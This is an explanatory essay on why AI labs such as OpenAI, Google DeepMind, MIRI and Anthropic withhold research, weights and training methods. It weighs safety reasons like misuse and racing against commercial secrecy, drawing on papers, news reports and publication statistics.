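# Safety reasons and commercial secrecy in what AI labs choose not to publish

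## What AI labs publish and what they withhold

AI labs are organizations that train large general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Meta, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, and, since 2021, Anthropic. Around 2018 the leading labs published most of their research, roughly as a university department would. By 2023 some of them had stopped telling outsiders how they built their best models.

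Publication restraint is a lab's decision to delay, limit or withhold research, technical details or a model that it could have made public. Labs have given two kinds of reason for it. Publication could help people do harm with AI, or speed up a race that leaves too little time for safety work. It could also help competitors. Either reason is enough to keep a lab quiet, so outsiders can't tell from its silence alone which one mattered.

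### What there is to publish

A language model is a network that predicts the next word of a text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until the predictions are good. After training, a lab has much more than a working model, and it can publish or withhold each part separately.

| Item | What it is | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Test scores and sample outputs | Learn what is possible and compare models |
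| Architecture and size | The design of the network and the number of its weights | Build an untrained copy and estimate what training it would cost |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that developers choose before training, such as how far each step moves the weights | Skip some of the trial runs that finding good settings takes |
| Data | The text, images and human feedback that the model learned from | Retrain the model, or search the data for bias and for private or copyrighted material |
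| Code | The programs that prepare data, run the training and score the model | Repeat the work and look for mistakes |
| Weights | The numbers the model learned | Run the model without the developer's permission, alter it and strip out its safeguards |
| Safety tests | Results of tests for dangerous or biased behavior, often in a document called a system card | See which risks the developer looked for |

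*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) splits the same material into 17 components and groups them by what they allow a user to do. With the architecture, the final weights, the results and some documentation, a user can study the model, change it and pass it on. To test the developer's claims, the user also needs the code and the evaluation data. Following the whole process requires all of that plus the training data, the code that prepared it and snapshots of the weights from partway through training. White and colleagues write that data is the part producers most often withhold.

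Weights differ from everything else in the table because they are the finished product, and a lab can't take them back once they are out. The usual alternative to releasing them is hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's servers, through an app or a programming interface (an API), and never receive the weights. The developer can then watch for abuse and cut off a user. But weights can leak even when a lab only offers hosted access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which ranks such arrangements from fully closed to fully open, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered through hosted access in 2022. Its weights leaked 12 days later.

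Published test results are also less useful when labs withhold details about their tests and training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Companies tended to publish capability and risk tests, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and readers can't rule this out without information about the training data.

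### The model and the method

A lab withholds a model when it doesn't let outsiders download the trained system, even if a paper explains how the lab made it. It withholds the method when it doesn't disclose the architecture, size, data, computing power or training procedure. A lab can do either without the other, and the two practices started at different times, though people who talk about labs "closing" often don't distinguish the two.

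In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but said it would not release the full version's weights, dataset or training code. The post did give the model's size (1.5 billion weights) and describe the data, 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that OpenAI had found through links rated well by users of the forum Reddit. OpenAI also published an accompanying technical paper and acknowledged that some researchers already had the technical capacity to reproduce the results.

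Four years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reversed the emphasis. It contains exam scores, benchmark results and a long system card. It discloses that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard type of network for language), that it learned from public and licensed data, and that human feedback shaped its answers afterward. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the computing power and the details of the data and training. One chart shows how accurately OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but its axis for computing power sets GPT-4 equal to 1, so readers can't tell how much was actually used.

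Some companies release a model's weights but say little about how they made it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scores of 32 and 26 out of 100, although both let anyone download their models. Meta, also known for open weights, published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero in the index on basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

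The average score across companies fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. I'd be tempted to

 read that as a retreat across the whole industry, but the index also changed its questions that year and set a higher bar for several of them, so stricter scoring accounts for some of the drop.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A safety reason for not publishing is that publication could harm others, and it comes in two forms. One is a misuse concern, the worry that someone will use a published model or method to do harm. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, for example, listed fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as things people might automate with the model.

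A race concern is the worry that publishing research speeds up rivals and leaves everyone less time for safety work. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, warned that the last stages of building AI more capable than humans could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." The Charter also predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce OpenAI's publishing, but it didn't say whether the race was one of them. It could plausibly be, since every method a lab publishes saves other labs the time of finding it.

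A reason for withholding something is commercial when it concerns the lab's advantage over competitors, its revenue or its legal risk. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot excerpted. Legal risk matters most for training data, because publishing a full list of it makes copyright suits easier to bring. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

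The race concern and the commercial reason are both grounds for keeping a method from rivals, and they differ only in why sharing it would be bad. A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals can sincerely hold both. The GPT-4 report cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for withholding details, without indicating how much each mattered.

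### Why companies published at all

Companies publish their research largely to help with recruitment. Machine-learning researchers mostly came from universities, where a career depends on papers, and they wanted to keep publishing after they left. *Nature* estimated in 2016 that 65% of the researchers at Google DeepMind, of whom it counted at least 144, had come straight from academia. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), the dissertation that cites this figure, draws on interviews with researchers in universities and companies. They understood that companies let staff publish to attract other researchers and to look cutting-edge. One industry researcher got a bonus for publishing. Another warned that labs could get "a bad reputation if they're not publishing quickly enough." The sample was small and not representative, but Apple's experience also suggests that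 publishing helps with recruitment.

Apple banned its AI researchers from publishing, to protect future products. Reisinger (2016), in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, reported that the ban hurt Apple's hiring and made people wonder whether the company was at the forefront of AI. According to 9to5Mac, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told a reporter that the strongest researchers avoid closed environments and want to know whether they will remain part of the scientific community. Apple gave in and lifted the ban in December 2016.

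The Apple story also shows how publishing gave companies credibility. Outsiders can't do much with a company's claim that its research is excellent, but they can read a paper and, if it has enough detail, try to repeat the work. Openness was also the custom. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called the decision to hold back GPT-2 unusual because AI researchers were normally "extremely open" about sharing trained models. OpenAI (2015) had itself promised in its founding announcement to strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world.

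So commercial interest favored openness at Apple in 2016 but secrecy at Google in 2023. To attribute the labs' growing secrecy to competition, one has to explain what changed. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economics paper, describes earlier work on corporate research in which firms weigh the internal benefits of doing science against the harm of knowledge spilling over to rivals. On that view, a paper promotes the firm and does it little commercial harm until someone can use it to build a competing product.

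These incentives also favor publishing papers over releasing weights, because researchers build a reputation by describing new methods well, whether or not anyone can download the model. That may be part of why labs began withholding models years before they began withholding methods.

### A short timeline

- December 2015: OpenAI launches as a nonprofit that encourages its researchers to publish.
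- April 2018: OpenAI's Charter predicts that safety and security concerns will reduce its publishing.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- June 2020: OpenAI offers GPT-3 through a commercial API instead of releasing the weights.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- February 2023: Google tells researchers that products will come before papers.
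- March 2023: OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 report without the model's size or training details.

Counts of papers fit this sequence only loosely. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) looked at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and then declined. But the remaining industry papers documented their experiments better than earlier ones had. The study suggests that they may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds, which would mean that the commercially valuable research had gone elsewhere. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence of a general fall in corporate AI papers between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and connected the drop there with the lab's move from pure research to building Google's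 Gemini models. Counting papers is a poor way to measure secrecy about methods, though, because a report that withholds them, such as the GPT-4 report, still counts as a publication.

### Four explanations

There are four main ways to relate the two kinds of reason:

- Safety came first, and labs began to withhold their work because they feared misuse or a race.
- Competition would have closed the labs anyway once their models became valuable products, whatever anyone believed about safety.
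- Safety was a cover, meaning that the safety reasons labs gave did not affect their decisions, which would have been the same without them.
- Sincere advocates and companies reinforced each other, as safety arguments made restraint respectable and commercial rewards made it last.

The competition and cover explanations are compatible but distinct. Someone can believe that OpenAI held back GPT-2 out of real worry and still think that competition would have made the industry secretive by 2023. Anyone who calls the worry a cover believes it played no part even in the GPT-2 decision.

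Dates should separate some of these. If safety came first, restraint should begin before the labs have much to sell, and internal documents from that period should contain the same worries as the public statements. If competition was enough, secrecy should follow products and serious rivals, and it should turn up at companies that never made a safety argument, as it did at Apple before 2016. The choice of what to withhold matters too. A lab that mainly fears misuse has most reason to guard whatever helps an attacker and can afford to be generous with the rest. A lab that mainly fears competitors will guard whatever is expensive to rediscover, dangerous or not. (A race concern predicts nearly the same choice as a commercial reason, so this test works much better on claims about misuse.)

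The cover explanation is tested most clearly when safety and profit conflict. It predicts that a lab will release a risky model when release is profitable, and that it won't accept a costly delay for safety's sake. The reinforcement explanation predicts that restraint will start with a specific worry about harm, spread to details outside that worry, and continue after the original danger has turned out to be small.

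## The case that withholding was a safety measure

The safety case for withholding research combines a misuse argument with a race argument. Researchers at Oxford had published careful versions of both by early 2020, a few months before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017, first version 2016) analyzes the race, and Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) analyzes misuse. So nobody invented these arguments to defend GPT-3's paid access, though a company could still have adopted them later for that purpose.

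### How publication could help people do harm

AI researchers normally share trained models so that colleagues can check the work, just as other scientists share data. According to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, reviewers ask whether a shared model performs as well as its makers claim. Meanwhile anyone can download it, so the question of who should have it is already settled by the time a government considers regulating its use.

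Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication makes an attacker more dangerous only if he didn't already have the knowledge and is able to use it. The people it helps most are therefore in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. A government with its own AI researchers may gain little from a paper, and so may a petty criminal who can't follow it. The effect also depends on what the lab releases. An idea is most useful to strong groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help anyone who couldn't afford to train the model.

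Publication also helps defenders if they learn something new from it, can build a protection and can get people to adopt it. These conditions often hold in computer security. A programmer can fix a software flaw in weeks, and automatic updates carry the fix to everyone, so security researchers usually publish a flaw after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed this custom without checking whether the same conditions hold for AI.

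AI misuse is often hard to prevent because much of it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognize each other by voice, and no software update will change that. A detector for artificial voices might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and interrupting many innocent ones because of false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to select whatever gets past it. A University of Washington team had this problem with Grover, a model they built to write fake news for study. Once they had discarded the articles their detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest, unless they trained it on many new examples.

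Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases." They consider only security, and say the scientific and economic benefits of a publication could still outweigh the damage.

Companies still disagree about whether broad access to models helps defenders more than attackers. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favors defenders. He worried in Anthropic's statement on open weights that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defense would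 take years even in the best case. He wanted developers to test for this before release. That seems right, since the balance could easily differ between biology and, say, spam.

The last step in the misuse argument is that publication is irreversible. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that once a developer has shared model weights or other information, it can't revoke them or stop recipients from passing them on. A developer who withholds something can still publish it later. When a lab is very unsure about a model's risks, this is a reason to wait, although waiting has drawbacks too.

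### How publication could cost a leader time for safety

The race argument applies even if nobody who reads a lab's papers means harm. Bostrom considers several developers trying to build AI much more capable than people. If they share their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front and the leader will have a smaller lead.

A small lead makes it hard to pause. Some safety work may be possible only when the system is almost finished, because it depends on the system's details. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can do it and still finish first. If the nearest rival is two months behind, the careful developer will lose the lead, possibly to someone who skips the work. Having more rivals near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without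 safeguards, and harder for them all to agree not to.

A small lead also makes it hard for a developer to accept a weaker system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could use the slow version while looking for a better solution, but one with close competitors would fall behind.

A simpler version of the race argument is that publication brings advanced AI sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. Bostrom finds this plausible but gives it little weight, because he doubts that somewhat more or less openness would change the overall pace much. He worries more about the size of the lead.

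Secrecy helps in this way only if the lab in front uses its lead to work on safety. If it used the extra time to launch a product sooner, its secrecy would not benefit anyone else. A careless lab might even make things worse by staying ahead.

In 2017, Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was good in the near term, and he didn't recommend that labs become less open yet. He called his analysis of the long term "tentative and preliminary." If dangerously capable AI was still far off, he reasoned, anything a lab published then would have spread by the time a lead mattered, so a lab could start open and become secretive later. But he noted that a lab that remains free to do this can't use its openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

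He also wanted labs to keep publishing safety techniques, as long as these didn't reveal too much else, and to be open about their goals and how they are governed. A lab that follows his argument would keep secret the methods that make its models more capable.

### When withholding does more good than harm

Withholding helps when the harm it prevents outweighs the value of the defensive and scientific work it rules out. How much harm it prevents depends largely on how soon others find the same thing.

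Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new method will be useful for 24 months before something better replaces it. If the lab publishes it, attackers use it at once and do 10 units of harm a month, even though defenders have studied it too. If the lab withholds it, attackers do no harm with it until they discover it themselves, and then they do 12 units a month because defenders are unprepared. The attackers tell nobody about their discovery, so other scientists never get the method, which is a loss of 60 units.

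| | Lab publishes | Lab withholds, attackers need 24 months | Lab withholds, attackers need 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of misuse | 24 | 0 | 22 |
| Harm per month | 10 | none | 12 |
| Total harm from misuse | 240 | 0 | 264 |
| Lost scientific use | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total cost | 240 | 60 | 324 |

If attackers need T months to rediscover the method, withholding it causes a loss of 12 × (24 − T) + 60 units, compared with 240 units for publishing it. Withholding causes the smaller loss only when T is greater than nine, so the lab should withhold the method if rediscovery takes two years and publish it if rediscovery takes two months.

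A real lab has to guess all of these quantities, and one that profits from secrecy has an incentive to overestimate how long rediscovery will take. Researchers sometimes make the opposite mistake and say that a risky paper does no damage because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to leave this out of the decision and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise every group can use the others as an excuse to publish, and the result gets out even if all of them would have preferred restraint. Shevlane and Dafoe do count the chance that attackers will make the discovery on their own, since no publication rule would stop that.

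This seems right to me as a way of choosing a rule for everyone. But a lab that withholds while its competitors publish prevents little harm and still faces most of the disadvantages of withholding. So the misuse argument is a better reason for labs to agree to withhold than for one lab to withhold alone.

### Letting people use a model without giving it to them

A developer can also try to publish only the harmless part of its work. Shevlane thinks this usually fails for practical knowledge, because anyone who knows enough to use a technology for good also knows enough to misuse it. Researchers at Microsoft faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They released the model but left out the last piece of code needed to get text from it. The chatbot was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run all of it and get the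 offensive replies too.

Shevlane's alternative is structured access, in which people can use a model but don't get the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. The developer needs two sets of controls:

- Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3 into those it generally considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case.
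- Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around those rules. Besides keeping the weights to itself, the developer can limit how many questions each customer asks, so that nobody collects enough answers to train a copy.

Shevlane compares this with laboratories that make DNA to order. They have to screen each order for dangerous sequences, but they still supply customers who have a legitimate use.

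Structured access makes withholding less harmful to defenders if they get access first. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organizations early use of the company's models for cybersecurity, so that they can find and fix flaws without receiving the weights. The same controls also protect the developer's business. Limiting users' questions makes it harder to copy a product as well as to remove its safeguards, and Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-3 was partly commercial.

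Solaiman describes six levels of access and assigns models to these levels according to how their developers first released them. The examples below come from that scheme.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected results | Gopher, a DeepMind language model |
| Staged release | Larger versions over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | Use of the model through a website or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
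| API access | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with limited ways to adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 researchers in a project called BigScience |

More open releases let outsiders study a model more thoroughly but give the developer less control over what people do with it. Even intermediate levels of access can reveal some undisclosed details. Solaiman mentions that outsiders used testing software from the research group EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

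In Solaiman's data for 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion weights were mostly toward the open end of the range, and larger ones from big companies tended to be closed. This fits the misuse argument, because larger models were generally more capable. But they were also more expensive to train and more valuable to sell, so the pattern doesn't show whether companies withheld them for safety or commercial reasons.

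### Restraint at MIRI and Anthropic

When an organization has nothing to sell, its decision to withhold research is easier to attribute to safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that worked on the theory of keeping advanced AI under human control. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default," meaning that results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular safety benefit.

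One of MIRI's reasons was that ideas for controlling AI might also make AI more capable. The announcement, which several MIRI staff members wrote under the byline of its director, Nate Soares, explains this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster, and sharing a safety idea like that is harmless. But probability theory helped researchers develop the programs that now recognize images, even though people can run those programs without thinking much about probability. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find, and preferred to delay publication, possibly for a long time.

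This is stricter than Bostrom's advice to share safety techniques. The two positions differ mostly over how cleanly anyone can separate safety research from capabilities research. MIRI also found that worrying about publication hindered its researchers' thinking. They had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private.

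MIRI expected secrecy to make new researchers harder to attract and assess, show donors less of what they were funding, and reduce feedback from outside scientists. It considered these drawbacks substantial. The policy didn't benefit any product, so the safety reason is unlikely to have been a cover. But MIRI also wanted to save the time it takes to explain half-finished ideas, and it thought secrecy would help its researchers concentrate, a benefit it compared to the one startups get from working in secret. I take the policy as good evidence that some people sincerely feared what publication could do, but as much weaker evidence about why companies with products published less.

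Anthropic, a company, does draw the line that MIRI found hard to draw. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides Anthropic's research into work that makes models generally more capable, work on training them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and work on testing whether that training succeeds. Anthropic generally doesn't publish the first kind, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It presents its safety research as a benefit to the whole field.

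That is close to the selective secrecy Bostrom recommended, though Anthropic's stated reason concerns the overall pace of progress, the effect he considered weaker. That reason is hard to check because a company with no interest in safety would also keep its capability methods from competitors.

Two other details in the document are stronger evidence. Anthropic says it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it publicly. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If that account is right, Anthropic gave up a chance to release a product early, which it didn't need to do to keep its methods secret. The company has also published work on training methods that it describes as economically valuable, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which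 trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anthropic acknowledges that people in AI safety often debate whether developing this method was really safety research, and says that it was. A company that guarded everything of commercial value would not have published this work. Still, Anthropic decides which of its projects count as safety research, and outsiders mostly have to accept its labels.

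### Power and outside scrutiny

The most serious objection to this case is that secrecy puts a few companies in charge of a powerful technology and prevents outsiders from checking their work. People worried about AI safety have raised it themselves. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create very capable AI and decide its values. Solaiman adds that a small group of developers may overlook harms to people unlike themselves. Labs that keep their weights private also have a conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that these labs stand to gain when governments scrutinize competitors that release theirs.

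Shevlane replies to the part about power that releasing a model lets each recipient use it as he likes but gives none of them a say over how the others use it. If democratic control means that people decide together what a technology may do, an open release makes it harder, because nobody can enforce the decision. Wider availability doesn't necessarily help weaker people either, just as the police still make the arrests even though anyone can buy handcuffs. An employee who downloads a workplace surveillance system has no authority to use it on his boss. Shevlane proposes keeping the model on the developer's servers but letting governments or independent bodies set the rules for access.

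Bostrom accepts that openness makes it less likely that one small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI, and he finds that attractive. But he worries that many independent AI powers would find it harder to coordinate, for instance to keep a cheap and devastating weapon out of use. He tentatively judges that the political effects of openness on balance increase the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

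Shevlane argues persuasively that publishing a model doesn't distribute power evenly. But his remedy depends on outside institutions that can overrule a developer, and he was describing what governments and independent bodies could do, not oversight that already applied to GPT-3. Without such institutions, structured access leaves the developer in charge, as the critics say.

Defenders of withholding accept much of the case for outside scrutiny. Bostrom expects developers to fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because a model that can't do its job fails visibly and an unsafe one may not. Outsiders can correct that bias, so he wants them to contribute to safety work and to see a lab's plans even when they can't see its code. Shevlane suggests that an outside researcher could send the developer a program that examines a model's inner workings. The developer would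 run it and return the results without handing over the weights. Neither offers a safety reason for withholding the details outsiders need to judge ordinary safety tests, unless those details would help an attacker or a rival.

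## The case that competition would have closed the labs anyway

Companies in most industries hide valuable methods from their rivals for reasons that have nothing to do with AI risk. On the competition explanation, AI labs were unusually open only while they had little to sell.

### When publishing stops paying

Rivals can use a published method at once, so the gains in recruitment and prestige from a paper must outweigh the lost lead. In *Bread Upon the Waters*, Shvadron (2025) reviews earlier research that found some scientists accept lower pay for the right to publish. Economists therefore tend to see a company's publication policy as a bargain between scientists who want recognition and managers who fear imitation.

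Google seems to have made this bargain part of how it promoted researchers. Shvadron quotes B. K. Lee, a former employee of the research lab Google Brain, who claimed in the essay *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) that Google for some time tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work. Lee drafted the essay in December 2022 while wondering about the future of the job, and Google laid Lee off the following month.

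Companies also gain when outsiders build on their papers. Shvadron found that US public companies' own patents directly cited only 7% of the papers the companies published from 1990 to 2012. Another 33% contributed to the same company's patents indirectly, through outside research that built on them. IBM's discovery of a new kind of superconductor in 1986 is an extreme case. Sixteen IBM patents cited the original paper and were worth about $146 million to the company, while another 563 cited outside work that followed from it and were worth $1.9 billion.

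Good papers attract both outside attention and company money, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that one causes the other. Shvadron therefore used attention that papers gained by chance, when they appeared in the same journal issue as work by famous scientists. Outside research that grew from this extra attention led companies to invest more in science and helped them keep their researchers. The benefits were larger in young fields and where the company had its own patents and research capabilities.

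AI in 2017 was that sort of field, at least for a company with Google's computers and users. Publishing became less comfortable once the people building on a paper were competitors with their own products. Shvadron's data end in 2012, though, so applying them to AI labs takes some extrapolation.

The balance is easy to write down. Suppose that publishing a method brings a company benefits worth B, through hiring, prestige and useful outside research. It also costs the company m months of its lead, and each month of lead is worth v in profit. Publishing pays when

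B > m × v.

When a lab has no product, a month's lead (v) is worth close to nothing, so almost any benefit from publishing (B) is enough to justify it. If B is $20 million and the paper gives away a six-month lead (both numbers are invented), publishing is worthwhile until v reaches about $3.3 million. A successful product can push v past that point without changing anyone's opinion about safety. A company can also compromise by delaying the paper, which reduces the number of months given away (m) and still lets the researchers publish.

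### Google before ChatGPT

Google published important methods for years. In 2004 two of its engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, described MapReduce, the system that let Google's programmers spread one computation over thousands of cheap machines. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, finds it astonishing that they published this. Google kept the code, but the paper contained enough detail for Doug Cutting, then at Yahoo, and his colleague Mike Cafarella to lead development of a free equivalent called Hadoop. This did little visible harm to Google's main business, search. In 2024 a US court put Google's share of the US general search market at 89.2%.

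Google researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says he saw what it could do the day after the paper came out. His colleague Alec Radford began testing larger and larger versions, and the work led to GPT, whose last letter stands for Transformer. MacKenzie points out that people can put most search queries to a chatbot instead of a search engine. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned three-quarters of its 2024 revenue from advertising, mostly from ads beside search results. This time, a rival had used Google's research to build something that threatened Google's income.

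Google was much more careful with its finished chatbots. Its researchers built one called Meena, later renamed LaMDA, but didn't get permission to release it. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that it wouldn't be responsible for Google to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls." OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later. According to *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023), Google had let several authors try a writing assistant based on LaMDA. One of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, found it of little use but believed Google was being thoughtful and cautious.

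Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told the researcher Ben Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google held back language models, including LaMDA. She knew this could sound like public relations, but she thought everyone above her in management was really worried about the models falling into the wrong hands. She said Google was reluctant to put text-generating models even into its internal products.

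Turc's account is some of the better evidence that a safety reason affected decisions at a large company, because she was describing the views of people she had worked for and no longer had to defend them. But it doesn't cover all of Google's decisions. Google let anyone download T5, a language model with 11 billion weights, in October 2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. It released the Switch Transformer in 2021, then withheld its big 2022 language models, LaMDA and PaLM.

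Google also had business reasons not to release a chatbot to the public. Microsoft had released one called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrawn it within a day, after users taught it to repeat racist abuse. An analyst told O'Brien that a search company had more to lose than most from a program that gives wrong answers. Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's inventors, told the Financial Times that Google preferred to improve the products it already had.

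In its antitrust case over search, the US Justice Department argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and held the technology back for fear of losing its monopoly, according to Fortune (2023). The department's evidence included how quickly Google released AI tools after Microsoft entered the race. That speed suggests Google could have released a chatbot earlier, but it doesn't explain why Google didn't. The court ruled in 2024 that Google was a monopolist, but according to MacKenzie it based this on the deals that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers.

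Whichever motive was stronger, caution cost Google little money before ChatGPT. The company was already earning a fortune from search, and no rival was taking its users, so a sincere worry about misuse could be enough to make it hold back.

### Products before papers

ChatGPT made caution a commercial disadvantage. Google told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response, according to a memo O'Brien mentions, and 80,000 employees helped test the chatbot that became Bard. Google opened Bard to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release.

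In the same few months, Google adopted its rule that products come before papers. Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements* attributes the rule to Jeff Dean, who had helped publish MapReduce nineteen years earlier. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* says Google acted partly out of concern that its research had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google also introduced measures to get research into products faster. These articles don't corroborate each other, because they all rest on one Washington Post report, which relied on people familiar with the meeting.

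Google's restraint therefore moved in two directions at once.

| | Before ChatGPT | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on new methods | Google usually published them | Google held them until it had used the work in a product |
| Use of its best chatbots | Google allowed limited tests | Anyone could use them through Bard, later renamed Gemini |
| Weights of its best language models | Google released some and withheld others | Google withheld them |

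Google began offering a chatbot to the public just as it became less willing to share papers with other researchers. A fear of competitors explains both changes, because Google needed a chatbot to keep its users, and publishing would have given rivals its next invention. A growing fear of misuse would not produce this pattern, because someone who wants to write spam or impersonate people needs a working model, which is what Google released.

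Concern about a race explains the secrecy a little better. A lab that feared a race might well stop giving OpenAI free research. But it would have had no reason to rush out its own chatbot, or to allow publication only after a product launch. If a method is dangerous because it speeds up rivals, it is still dangerous after Google has built it into search.

Google decided to release a chatbot within weeks of a rival's success, though Ghahramani had called such a release irresponsible in November. Hosted access may have given Google enough control over a chatbot, and the company had been testing LaMDA for some time. These factors may have made the decision easier, but they don't explain its timing.

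The timing poses one problem for the competition explanation. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, but Google went on publishing its methods for more than two years. Google seems to have changed its policy in response to a product that could take away its own customers, since a commercial product in the same field was evidently not enough.

### DeepMind's embargo

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that the combined lab, Google DeepMind, had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

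Google's DeepMind now waits six months before releasing papers on generative AI that it considers "strategic", according to Márquez's summary of a report in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says that researchers also need several people's approval before they publish anything. One current researcher couldn't imagine the lab releasing the Transformer paper for general use today.

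The papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked altogether say more about its motives than the delay does. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions three kinds:

- papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models
- comparisons with competitors that made Gemini look bad
- some papers that revealed weaknesses in other companies' AI systems, which DeepMind feared would seem hostile

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as a company whose models' weaknesses DeepMind had kept quiet about.

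Hiding a comparison that Gemini loses protects only Google. Papers that reveal details of Gemini are harder to judge, since those details could conceivably help an attacker as well as a competitor. A lab could also have a good safety reason for not disclosing a flaw in someone else's system, at least until the owner has fixed it, but the scientists reported a different reason. If they are right, commercial secrecy at DeepMind extended to research that might have made other companies' models safer.

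DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but replied that it still shares a lot of research. It said it was committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. Publication counts support the claim that it still shares a lot. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* credits Google and DeepMind together with 969 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions. It credits Carnegie Mellon, the most productive of the six universities in the study, with 878, and OpenAI with 64. But a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that its competitors would most like to read.

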